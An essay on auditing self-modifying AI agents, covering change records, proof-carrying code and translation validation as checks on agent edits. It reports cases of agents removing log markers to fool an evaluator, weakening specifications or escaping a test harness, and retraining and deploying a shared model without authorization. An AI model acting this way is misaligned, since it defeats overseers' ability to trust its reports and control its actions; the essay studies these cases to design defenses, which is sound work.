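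Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. Suppose each of three reviewers catches a third of the bad edits. All three miss about 30% of them if their misses are independent, but 67%, the same as a single reviewer, if their blind spots are identical.

Some evidence suggests that models tend to fail on the same tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents, all from one model family, on 55 bug repairs. The average agent failed 35.6% of the tasks. At least half of the agents failed on 42% of the tasks, compared with about 7% expected if each agent had failed independently at the average rate. The figure is only suggestive for code review, because the agents were repairing bugs rather than reviewing edits, and some tasks are harder for every agent. Model reviewers from different companies might have fewer failures in common.

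Ouroboros has safeguards besides review. A separate supervisor program handles the emergency stop command before the agent sees it, and the agent cannot raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they have followed only one lineage for a long time. The owner can also turn off the review of the whole codebase.

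### Changes that no scaffold diff contains

Even perfect review of a scaffold would miss changes to the model. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular tested whether an agent would make such a change without being asked. One copy of an open-weights model, which anyone can download and change, ran a coding agent. Another copy ran an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called kelp. The application got none of the test queries right.

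The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application, but it also had access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further and deployed the result, which then ran both the application and all future copies of the agent.

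Agents were more likely to propose training when they had the tools and weights for it, and less likely when the application had a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. An agent may do this without bad intent, since training is a reasonable way to teach a model a language it doesn't know.

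The consequences could go well beyond the repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the training removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes reached every service that used the model. Training the model and installing it could each be legitimate, but nobody had separately authorized doing both. An auditor who read only the application's diffs might have found nothing unusual.

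In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights directly, without a training run. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents that act in an environment, and argues that such an update is an explicit edit that people can read, test and undo. This is an advantage over training, which can change billions of weights at once. But even someone who knows exactly which weights changed still has to test the model to find out what the change does.

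An agent can also switch to a different model through its settings. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that this could make the agent more capable or change what it refuses to do, while the visible task interface stays the same. Ouroboros therefore records the choice of model as an audited change. A supplier can change an agent too. Anthropic's faulty updates in spring 2026 affected its toolkit for building agents, so an agent built on it could have become worse without any edit to its own files.

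### The argument for auditing the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which auditors look for changes to the model and miss changes to the scaffold. Their criterion, as noted earlier, is that the gains from repeated rounds of revision cannot add up to more than the room left for improvement. Let $V(z_0)$ be the quality of the first draft, $\eta_t$ the gain that round $t$ can be relied on to bring on average, and $B$ the highest quality the agent can reach. Then

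$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0).$$

If the first draft has a quality of 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.6, quality can rise by 0.02 per round for at most ten rounds. But if the agent writes a new testing tool that raises the ceiling to 0.8, the gains can continue for up to ten more. A log of the model's weights would show no change in either period.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra with Lean, which refuted one of their conjectures. Lean can't check whether a real agent extends its reach by rewriting its scaffold.

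The data fit the criterion but don't establish it. When Claude Sonnet repeatedly revised its bug repairs, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. The remaining tasks were also becoming fewer and harder, which could explain the decline without any ceiling. In 70% of the AI-assisted programming sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed fell over the session, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern.

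The proposed experiment would keep one model and compare four scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second lets the agent run tests, the third adds code search, and the fourth lets the agent write tools and keep them for later rounds. Every agent would go through every round on the same tasks, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of many tries.

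If the hypothesis is right, that share should level off higher with each scaffold that adds new abilities, and only with the fourth should it be able to rise again during a run. If the share is the same for all four, these scaffolds do not extend what the agent can do, and auditing the model alone would miss nothing they add. The hypothesis would also fail if every scaffold showed the same slowdown as human programmers.

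Even a positive result would give an auditor only part of what they need, because the criterion measures quality. An edit that gives an agent access to customer records may be the most important one in the lineage without changing the agent's coding score.

### What a useful change record would contain

An auditor needs records of both the scaffold and the model, and enough information to test a change as well as read it. For each accepted edit, a useful record would include:

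- the full diff, covering prompts and settings as well as code, with a fingerprint and a link to the parent version
- the exact model and its settings, with a fingerprint of the weights where the owner has them
- for a change to the weights, the training data and the name of whoever approved putting the new model into service
- what the agent had in view when it wrote the edit, such as failure logs, older skills and benchmark tasks
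- the acceptance test as it stood at the time and all results, including those of rejected proposals
- the reviewers' complete comments, which models they were, and which files they saw
- what the new version can access that the old one could not, such as networks, passwords, training tools or the means to install a model
- results for the old and new versions on the same tasks, including some that played no part in choosing the edit

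A program that the agent cannot edit should write this record, and nobody should be able to alter earlier entries. Ouroboros keeps its benchmark results this way, in append-only logs that also list skipped and failed attempts.

The entry on access would help most with the volume of edits, because it is a better guide than length to which diffs people should read. In the password example, it would flag the third edit, which lets the agent post files on a public website. In Irregular's experiment, it would have shown before the task began that a maintenance agent could train and install a model. The owner could then have removed that access or required approval to use it.

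## Proof-carrying code: a checkable proof with each change

An auditor who reads a diff has to work out what the edit can do. Proof-carrying code shifts that work to the author of the code, who attaches a formal proof that the code obeys a stated rule. The receiver runs a small program that checks the proof. Necula and Lee developed the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for operating systems, where users sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel, the core program that controls the machine.

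The division of labor works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the author or the author's tools. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows where code came from but not whether it is safe.

### From policy to check

The method has four steps:

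1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It defines what the code may do, which axioms a proof may use, and what the receiver guarantees when it starts the code. This last part is the precondition.
2. The producer computes a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, no run of the code can break the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
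4. The receiver computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. If so, it runs the code.

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, stresses that both sides compute the formula. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. In the rare cases where the proof still fits, the altered code may behave differently but still obeys the policy.

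### An array-bounds example

Suppose a program gets an array $a$ of $n$ numbers, stored at positions 0 to $n-1$, and an input $x$. The policy allows it to read $a[k]$ only if $0 \le k < n$, because any other position belongs to somebody else's data. The precondition is that $x$ is not negative. The program has four lines:

1. Set $i$ to $x + 1$.
2. If $i$ is at least $n$, go to line 4.
3. Read $a[i]$.
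4. Stop.

The producer computes the formula from the end of the program back to the start. Line 4 requires nothing. Line 3 requires $0 \le i < n$. Because of line 2, the program reaches line 3 only if $i < n$, so the requirement becomes "if $i < n$, then $0 \le i < n$". Line 1 sets $i$ to $x+1$, so the producer writes $x+1$ wherever $i$ appears. With the precondition added, the verification condition is

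$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } n:\quad x \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \big(x+1 < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le x+1 < n\big).$$

The proof is that since $x$ is not negative, $x+1$ is not negative either, and the formula already assumes that $x+1 < n$. On a real processor, adding 1 to the largest possible number gives 0, so Necula and Lee's axioms describe 64-bit arithmetic instead of ordinary arithmetic.

Suppose an edit deletes line 2 to make the program faster. The formula becomes "if $x \ge 0$, then $0 \le x+1 < n$", which is false when $x = n-1$. No proof of it exists, so the receiver rejects the edit without running it.

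A precondition can make such a test unnecessary. Necula and Lee's policy for network packets guarantees that each packet has at least 64 bytes, so a program that reads the word at byte 40 needs no test. When they wrote the same programs in Modula-3, a safe programming language, they could not tell the compiler about this minimum, so it inserted checks that ran on every packet.

When a safe program is hard to prove safe, the producer can add a run-time test, as line 2 does here, to make the formula easier to prove. Loops are harder to handle because the proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program goes around the loop. In Necula's program for adding up a list, the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

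### What the packet filters showed

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. They wrote four in machine-level code and proved that each reads only the packet and a small scratch area, writes only to the scratch area, and always finishes.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
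|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and finding one took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help. The kernel checks each proof once, and the filter then runs at full speed. The standard method at the time was about ten times slower because it interpreted each filter and checked every memory access. For the last filter in the table, the faster running speed made up for the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee measured.

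These programs were tiny and had no loops. A separate 39-instruction program with a loop took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program size, though this did not happen in their examples.

### Shrinking the trusted base

In Necula and Lee's system, the receiver has to trust the checker, the axioms and the program that computes the formula. Their checker was about five pages of C code, but the program that computes the formula can be much larger. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that it was 23,000 lines in one later system. A bug in that program could lead the producer to prove the wrong formula and the receiver to check the proof against it.

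Appel's alternative removes that program. It defines in logic how each instruction changes the state of the machine, and leaves out any step that the policy forbids. A forbidden read, for example, leads nowhere. If $s \mapsto s'$ means that the machine can go from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step, and $\mapsto^*$ means in any number of steps, then

$$\text{safe}(s) \;\equiv\; \forall s'.\; (s \mapsto^* s') \Rightarrow \exists s''.\; (s' \mapsto s'').$$

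A state is safe if the machine, starting from it, can always take another permitted step. The producer has to prove this from basic mathematics, and must also prove every shortcut that the earlier systems used without proof. This makes the proofs harder but leaves the receiver with less to trust.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a proof-carrying code system with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. An earlier system for Java programs that also used proofs had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java systems had 50,000 to 200,000. Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 specify what safety means. Most of those 1,865 describe the processor, and only 105 state the safety rule. A person can read 105 lines carefully, and needs to, because "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem", as Appel and colleagues put it.

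A proof about the finished machine code also removes the compiler from the trusted base. This would help against Thompson's attack, because the proof covers whatever the compiler put there. In October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof that covers an ordinary Linux program on x86 processors from start to finish (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). x86 is harder to model than newer designs but far more widely used.

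### A proof about an agent's edit

In a self-modifying agent, the model that writes an edit would be the producer, and a program the agent cannot alter would be the receiver. The agent never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

One useful rule would be that every tool call is logged with its marker. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its log markers broke this rule. To turn it into a policy, let $u$ be the number of tool calls that have no matching marked entry in the log. The policy has three parts:

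- Running a tool adds 1 to $u$.
- Writing a marked entry with the right name, input and result subtracts 1.
- The scaffold may send text to the model, or finish, only when $u = 0$.

The original scaffold runs a tool, writes the marked entries and sends the result to the model. The check works backward from the send, which requires $u = 0$. This requirement becomes $u - 1 = 0$ before the marked entries and $(u+1) - 1 = 0$, or $u = 0$, before the tool call. The precondition guarantees this because no call is outstanding at the start. The agent's edit replaced the marked entries with an ordinary one, which leaves $u$ unchanged. The requirement before the tool call is then $u + 1 = 0$, which is false, so the edit could not pass.

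Necula and Lee sketched a similar policy in which code must acquire a lock before it writes to shared data and release it before it returns. They thought their framework could already express such rules but had not yet tried it.

A proof for a real scaffold would also have to show that the log gets an entry when a tool crashes or runs out of time, that no later code deletes entries, and that the scaffold has no other way to run a tool. The last is hard to prove in Python, where a program can replace its own functions while running. An owner could ban such features, as Appel's policy bans any instruction it does not describe, but the agent could then no longer make some useful edits.

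The proof holds for any text the language model returns, just as a packet filter's proof holds for any packet data, so it does not depend on predicting the model's replies. Whatever the model writes, the resulting tool calls get logged.

For this rule, though, a record kept by the agent's container would be simpler and need no proof. Proofs are more useful where an outside program cannot detect a violation, or where stopping the agent mid-task would do damage.

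### Rules a proof can and cannot cover

Limits on file access resemble the array example, with a folder in place of the array. The proof must show that every file the scaffold writes is inside the permitted folder, even if the path goes through a link that leads elsewhere. Limits on spending and running time can also be stated precisely.

"The evaluator is unchanged" combines two rules. The first is that nobody has edited the evaluator's files, which the owner can check by comparing fingerprints, without a proof. The second is that the scaffold cannot influence anything the evaluator reads except by doing the task. This rule is needed because the evaluator may rely on code elsewhere, as it did on the markers, and the owner would have to list everything the evaluator reads.

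No one can yet state formally that a new prompt makes the agent wiser, so such claims still need to be tested on tasks. A rule that holds for every possible reply holds under every prompt, so proving it gives no reason to prefer one prompt to another. The length limit that made Anthropic's coding agent slightly worse would have passed any check of such a rule.

The certificate also does not show that an edit is useful. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite raises its utility, while proof-carrying code only has to show that the rewrite follows the policy. This weaker claim is much easier to prove, and it still prevents some faults from building up. If each certificate covers an entire new version, version 60 obeys the policy regardless of how versions 1 to 59 were produced.

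### Language models as proof writers

For decades, this method was impractical for most software because proofs took so much work to write. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. Language models have sharply reduced that work. They suit the method well because, as Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense in a proof, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

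Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read that many lines, but only the proof checker has to read them.

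The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, rather than a sample. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it doesn't cover the same library compiled for a different processor.

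OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a typical program as having 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs cause writes past the end of a buffer. In one case, Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard, which goes beyond proving the absence of crashes because code that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

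Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and applied a verification tool to it. This kind of work could matter for self-modifying agents because most of their scaffolds are written in Python, and a proof about a Python scaffold relies on the interpreter that runs it.

The best systems now score close to the maximum on benchmarks that supply the statement to prove. Goedel-Architect, for example, proves 99.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. For software, someone also has to write the statement to be proved.

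### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a model could supply a valid proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The logging rule can go wrong in a similar way. "Every tool call has a marked entry" rules out the edit that removed the markers. The similar-sounding "Every marked entry matches a tool call" allows it, because a log with no marked entries satisfies that rule automatically. If a model could choose between the two wordings, it could prove the second far more easily after deleting the markers.

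A producer can also cheat by changing the assumptions. In the array example, adding $x < n - 1$ to the precondition makes line 2 unnecessary, and the program reads out of bounds if a caller passes a larger $x$. Appel and colleagues show that a single bad axiom can be used to prove any statement. The receiver must therefore supply the axioms and the theorem, and the producer only the proof.

Much current practice breaks this rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had an AI model translate the company's toolkit for building agents into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. If the translation leaves out a feature of the real code, the proof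 does not cover that feature.

There are few figures on how often models write trivial specifications or weaken them to get a proof through. The risk is probably real, because the incentive is the same as in Vaid's experiments, where some agents wrote special cases to pass a faulty test. In the project with Theorem, the specifications came from existing tests, which left Claude less room to choose easy ones. But a program converted the tests into formal statements, so that conversion also has to be correct.

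Even with an honest specification, faults can remain in whatever the proof does not cover. The blog kirancodes.me describes an attack on a file-compression library verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been proved correct and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzz tests in parallel overnight against six parts of the library. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Claude did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, which the proofs assume is correct.

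Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A list of the proof's assumptions would help. The Ethereum Foundation gives one for its work on SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The list includes the description of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, the theorem statements and any axioms. An auditor of a self-modifying agent could ask for a similar list with every certificate, along with a fingerprint of the policy to show that the policy had not changed since the last version.

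The owner can also test the policy by submitting edits known to be bad, such as the one that removed the markers. If a model proves that such an edit obeys the policy, the policy is too weak.

### Agents whose answers are proofs

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Lean and rewrites itself. Lean checks the agent's proofs but not its edits to itself. The agent can edit its prompts, tools and working procedure, as well as the code that proposes the edits. A fixed program outside the agent runs Lean, keeps the scores and manages the benchmark.

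An answer counts only if this program can verify it again against the original theorem. The program rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or "admit", which Lean accepts as placeholders for a missing proof. It also rejects answers that declare a theorem of their own, since that could replace the hard statement with an easy one. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its files. The trick with the markers would not work here, because the score does not depend on anything the agent reports about itself.

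The starting agent made one attempt per theorem and proved 12.7% of 244 test problems. Over a run of 15 generations, Li and colleagues removed problems that every agent could solve and added new, often harder ones. The best agent from this run proved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from a run with a fixed set of problems. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test problems alone, but each method had only one run. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the run with changing problems and only two from the other, which gave the first method more chances to produce a high score.

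Progress was uneven. An agent from generation 9 proved only 11.9% of the test problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent. Lean verified every proof the agent got credit for, which guarantees that no false proof counts but does not prevent the agent from getting worse at finding valid ones.

The agents' descriptions of their own work were much less reliable than their proofs. The agents had to list the intermediate claims behind each proof, and the fixed program verified the claims that came with their own proofs. For one of the best agents at this, 173 claims passed and 958 were only labels, and a reader could not have told them apart without the program.

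The edits were tested only for whether the new code ran and returned the right kind of output. One agent passed these tests with a new search tool that started other programs, which the fixed program forbids. The tool crashed on nearly every task, and the agent's score fell back to the starting agent's level. A policy that forbids starting other programs would have exposed this edit before the evaluation, since nobody could have proved that the new code obeyed it. Another agent raised its limit on repair attempts to between 20 and 25 and solved only 3 of its 76 tasks. That edit broke no rule, so it would have passed the proof check, and only the benchmark could show that it was a bad change.

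## Translation validation: checking that a rewrite preserves meaning

Some edits should not change a program's behavior. A programmer moves repeated code into a function, or replaces a slow routine with a faster one, and expects the same results. Such an edit needs no new specification, because the old version already defines what the new one must do.

Compilers constantly make edits like these, and they sometimes get them wrong. Leroy's slides *Verifying a compiler* (2011) quote a team that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler the team tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

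### Checking the rewrite instead of the rewriter

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking the result of each compiler run instead of proving the whole compiler correct. They argued that such a proof is extremely complex and must be redone after even a minor change to the compiler, which discourages improvements. In their method, an analyzer compares the source program with the compiled one. If the compiled program is correct, the analyzer produces a proof, which a much simpler checker then verifies. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a case in which the two programs behave differently.

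Translation validation suits code written by language models, since nobody can prove that a model will always write correct code. A validator needs only the old and new code, so it works the same way whether a compiler, a person or a model wrote the new version.

### Refinement

Requiring a program and its rewrite to give the same result for every input is too strict for a language such as C, which leaves some behavior undefined. For example, a C program may do anything if a signed integer calculation exceeds the largest value its type can hold.

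Validators for such languages therefore check refinement. A new program refines an old one if, for every input, it can do only what the old program was allowed to do. It may have fewer possible behaviors than the old program. Where the old program allows only one result, refinement is the same as equality.

Suppose a compiler replaces $x \times 2 / 2$ with $x$. This is wrong for unsigned 32-bit integers, which wrap around to 0 after $2^{32}-1$. If $x = 2^{31}$, doubling gives 0, so the old code returns 0 but the new code returns $2^{31}$.

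For signed integers in C, the same rewrite is correct. If the doubled number fits, halving it gives $x$ again. If it doesn't fit, as with $x = 2^{30}$, the old program may do anything, including return $x$. The reverse rewrite, from $x$ to $x \times 2 / 2$, is wrong even for signed integers, because when $x = 2^{30}$ the old program must return $2^{30}$ and the new one may do anything.

A validator turns this into a question for a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a formula. The question is whether a counterexample exists. For the unsigned version, it is

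$$\text{Is there an } x \text{ with } 0 \le x < 2^{32} \text{ and } \left\lfloor \frac{2x \bmod 2^{32}}{2} \right\rfloor \ne x\,?$$

The solver answers yes and returns a value such as $2^{31}$. For the signed version, the validator asks only about inputs for which the old program's behavior is defined:

$$\text{Is there an } x \text{ with } -2^{31} \le 2x < 2^{31} \text{ and } \frac{2x}{2} \ne x\,?$$

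The answer is no, so the rewrite is valid. The solver gets this answer by reasoning about the formula, without trying the values one by one.

### Validators for GCC and LLVM

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for GCC, which transforms a program in a series of passes. The validator compares the program before and after a pass. It treats two runs as equivalent if they make the same function calls in the same order, with the same arguments and memory contents, and return the same result. GCC doesn't report what it changed, so the validator uses rules of thumb to match the two versions.

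Necula ran the validator while GCC compiled its own 5,909 functions and 2,627 functions of the Linux kernel. In separate tests, the validator exposed two known bugs in an older GCC. Its main weakness was false alarms, in which it failed to recognize that a rewrite was correct. These were rare for most passes, but for some they affected about one function in ten. In a program of only 100 lines, the validator reported three false alarms along with one of the known bugs. Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself.

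Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) made the opposite choice in *Alive2*, which checks rewrites in LLVM, a compiler framework used for C, Rust, Swift and other languages. They designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs. For example, it replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body, so it misses a fault that appears only in a later iteration. Alive2 flagged 121 rewrites in LLVM's own test programs, but 15 of those reports were due to bugs in Alive2 or to tests that are supposed to fail when such a tool is attached. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 bugs, 28 of which had fixes by publication.

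Alive2 caught 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs picked at random. One of the seven it missed appeared only after a loop had run about 65,000 times. Complete applications were harder to check. Compiling the database program SQLite produced about 12,200 pairs of old and new code. Alive2 validated 2,314 pairs, flagged 38 and ran out of time or memory on about 2,200. Most of the rest used features that it did not support.

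Validation also requires an exact definition of what the code means. Lopes and colleagues found that one LLVM instruction had at least five possible meanings when its input was ill-defined, and that different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could decide which rewrites were wrong.

### CompCert: one proof for every input

CompCert is a C compiler that its developers proved correct using the proof assistant Coq. The proof covers every program the compiler might translate, so nobody has to validate individual runs, and there are no timeouts or false alarms.

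CompCert can only use transformations that its developers have proved correct in advance. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that this limits what such a compiler can find, whereas an agent can invent a new algorithm and prove that particular rewrite correct. A rewriter that changes itself every round would also need a new proof every round, but a validator can stay fixed, which keeps the trusted base fixed too. Lopes and colleagues mention that some validators for single transformations have been formally verified, which is harder for general ones.

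### The inlining check for a growing library

When a system like DreamCoder moves shared code into a new library function, the rewritten programs should keep their meaning. Inlining reverses this step by replacing each call with the function's body and substituting the caller's arguments for its parameters. If the result is the original program, the extraction was correct.

For example, a program might compute $(w + 2) \times (h + 2)$. The system adds a function pad(x) = x + 2 and rewrites the program as pad(w) × pad(h). Inlining both calls gives $(w + 2) \times (h + 2)$ again, so the check passes. If a bug had produced pad(w) × pad(w), inlining would give $(w + 2) \times (w + 2)$, and the check would fail without either program being run.

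When DreamCoder rewrites list programs into calls to *map*, inlining leaves the function $z \mapsto z + z$ applied to the first element of the list. Evaluating that application then gives "first element plus first element", as in the original loop.

*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) uses a similar check in Lean. It expands the definitions in the old and new code and tests whether the results are the same. If they differ, it tries to show they are equal using algebraic laws. This check is stronger than testing. *SemaDiff* (2026) cites a study in which automatically generated tests missed some of the faults that arose when a refactoring moved code into a function.

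In ordinary programming languages, however, inlining can itself change what a program does, and then the check can pass when it should fail:

- Side effects: suppose a program computes read() + read(), where read() fetches the next number from the user. The system extracts double(x) = x + x and writes double(read()). Inlining restores the original text exactly. But if the user types 3 and then 5, the old program returns 8, while the new one reads only the 3 and returns 6.
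- Evaluation order: a program computes "if n > 0 then total / n, else 0". The system extracts choose(c, a, b), which returns a if c is true and b otherwise. Python computes all the arguments before it calls a function, so the new program divides by zero when n is 0. Inlining again restores the original.
- Floating point: computers round most decimal numbers, so $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ give slightly different results. A tool that regroups sums to find shared code can therefore change the answer. Even moving a sum can matter. Leroy shows a GCC bug in which a program computed $x + 1.0$ in two functions and found the results unequal, because only one of them had been rounded to 64 bits.

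The first two problems disappear if the system extracts a function only when every argument is a constant or a variable that nothing changes during the call. This rule would block some useful functions, which would then need a real validator.

Refinement also helps when somebody changes an existing library function. If the new version refines the old one, every program that calls the function keeps its behavior, so nobody has to examine the callers. For the earlier function that stopped returning 0 for an empty list, a validator would give the empty list as a counterexample.

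### When a language model does the rewriting

Language models often change a program's behavior when asked only to clean it up. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to leave a program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. The researchers then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different output for at least one input. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 passed the tests that came with the programs. The models are old, GPT-4o among them, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the tests are equally weak whichever model is used.

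Another option is to ask a model whether two programs are equivalent. *MatchFixAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code translated between programming languages. It gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, but agreed with earlier methods on only 72.8% of them. Some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the earlier methods. Ye and colleagues cite another checker, partly based on a model's judgment, with a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

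Language models are more useful when they write a proof that a separate program checks. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines GPT-5.5 with the proof assistant Lean. A conventional program splits the problem into cases and handles the routine ones, the model handles the rest, and Lean checks the result. On 148 LLVM rewrites, half of them wrong, the system proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. Alive2 proved only 20 of the 30 correct rewrites that had no loops and a fixed bit width, and timed out after two hours on each of the other 10. But it took less than a second on the easy half of those 30, where the new system typically needed about eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

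The proofs also cover loops of any length, but so far only simple loops that the rewrite removes. In one example, the rewrite replaces a loop that divides by repeated subtraction with a division instruction. To divide 17 by 5, the loop goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and counts three subtractions. At every point, the count so far plus the number of 5s that still fit into the remainder equals 3 (0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1, then 3 + 0). When the loop ends, no more 5s fit, so the count is the answer. This argument works for any number of rounds, whereas Alive2 would check only as many as its limit allows.

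Ye and colleagues let agents try any rewrite that might make code faster, provided they proved in Lean that the new code gives the same result as the old code for every input. The old code is the specification, so an agent cannot choose one that is easy to satisfy. The final check uses a fresh copy of the project, so the agent cannot alter the old code. GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions and proved them equivalent to the originals. The median speedup over all 189 was only 12%, but one rewrite of a function that finds the longest increasing sequence in a list ran more than 4,000 times faster.

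They also had agents translate real programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and optimize 17 of them. The agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses, by about 12% on average. The proofs cover only the step from the Lean translation to its faster version, and the translation had only been tested against the original. The agents also had to leave out functions that read or write files, because Lean does not define what those operations do. The optimized programs still ran at about 15% of the original speed.

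A proof of equivalence does not show that a rewrite is worthwhile. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), Alive2 confirmed that a model's rewrites were correct, but the rewritten programs took nearly twice as long to run, on average, as those from a conventional optimizer.

An agent can also change the program that does the rewriting, which is closer to self-modification. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 19 tasks that each called for a new optimization in LLVM. They ran each patched compiler on up to 1,000 test programs and checked the rewrites with Alive2, without trying to prove the patches themselves correct. Patches from the human developers and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no incorrect rewrites. GPT-5.4's patches produced at least one incorrect rewrite in 5 of the 19 tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini's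 did so in 7. LLVM's existing tests rarely exposed the agents' errors, and one test rejected a correct and faster result because it checked for particular instructions.

The checker needs protection from the rewriter. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model-based optimizer that found a memory exploit in the script that tested its output, and sometimes used it to escape the test. In the paper's own method, the model suggests only intermediate versions of a program, and a fixed set of rewrite rules must connect each version to the next, so a checker can confirm every step.

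### Splitting an agent's edit in two

An agent that improves itself changes its behavior on purpose, so a validator would have rejected the edits that raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark score. But many edits both reorganize code and change behavior, and an agent could submit the two parts separately so that the validator could check the reorganization.

The edit that let the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent view a chosen range of lines in a file could be split into two steps. The first would move the file-reading code into its own function, and a validator could check that the program's behavior stayed the same. The second would add the option to choose a range. Reviewers would then read only the second diff, and only that change would need benchmark results to justify it. A validator could even check part of the second step, namely that the new tool does exactly what the old one did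 whenever the agent does not specify a range. Ye and colleagues describe proofs of this conditional kind for code specialized to certain inputs.

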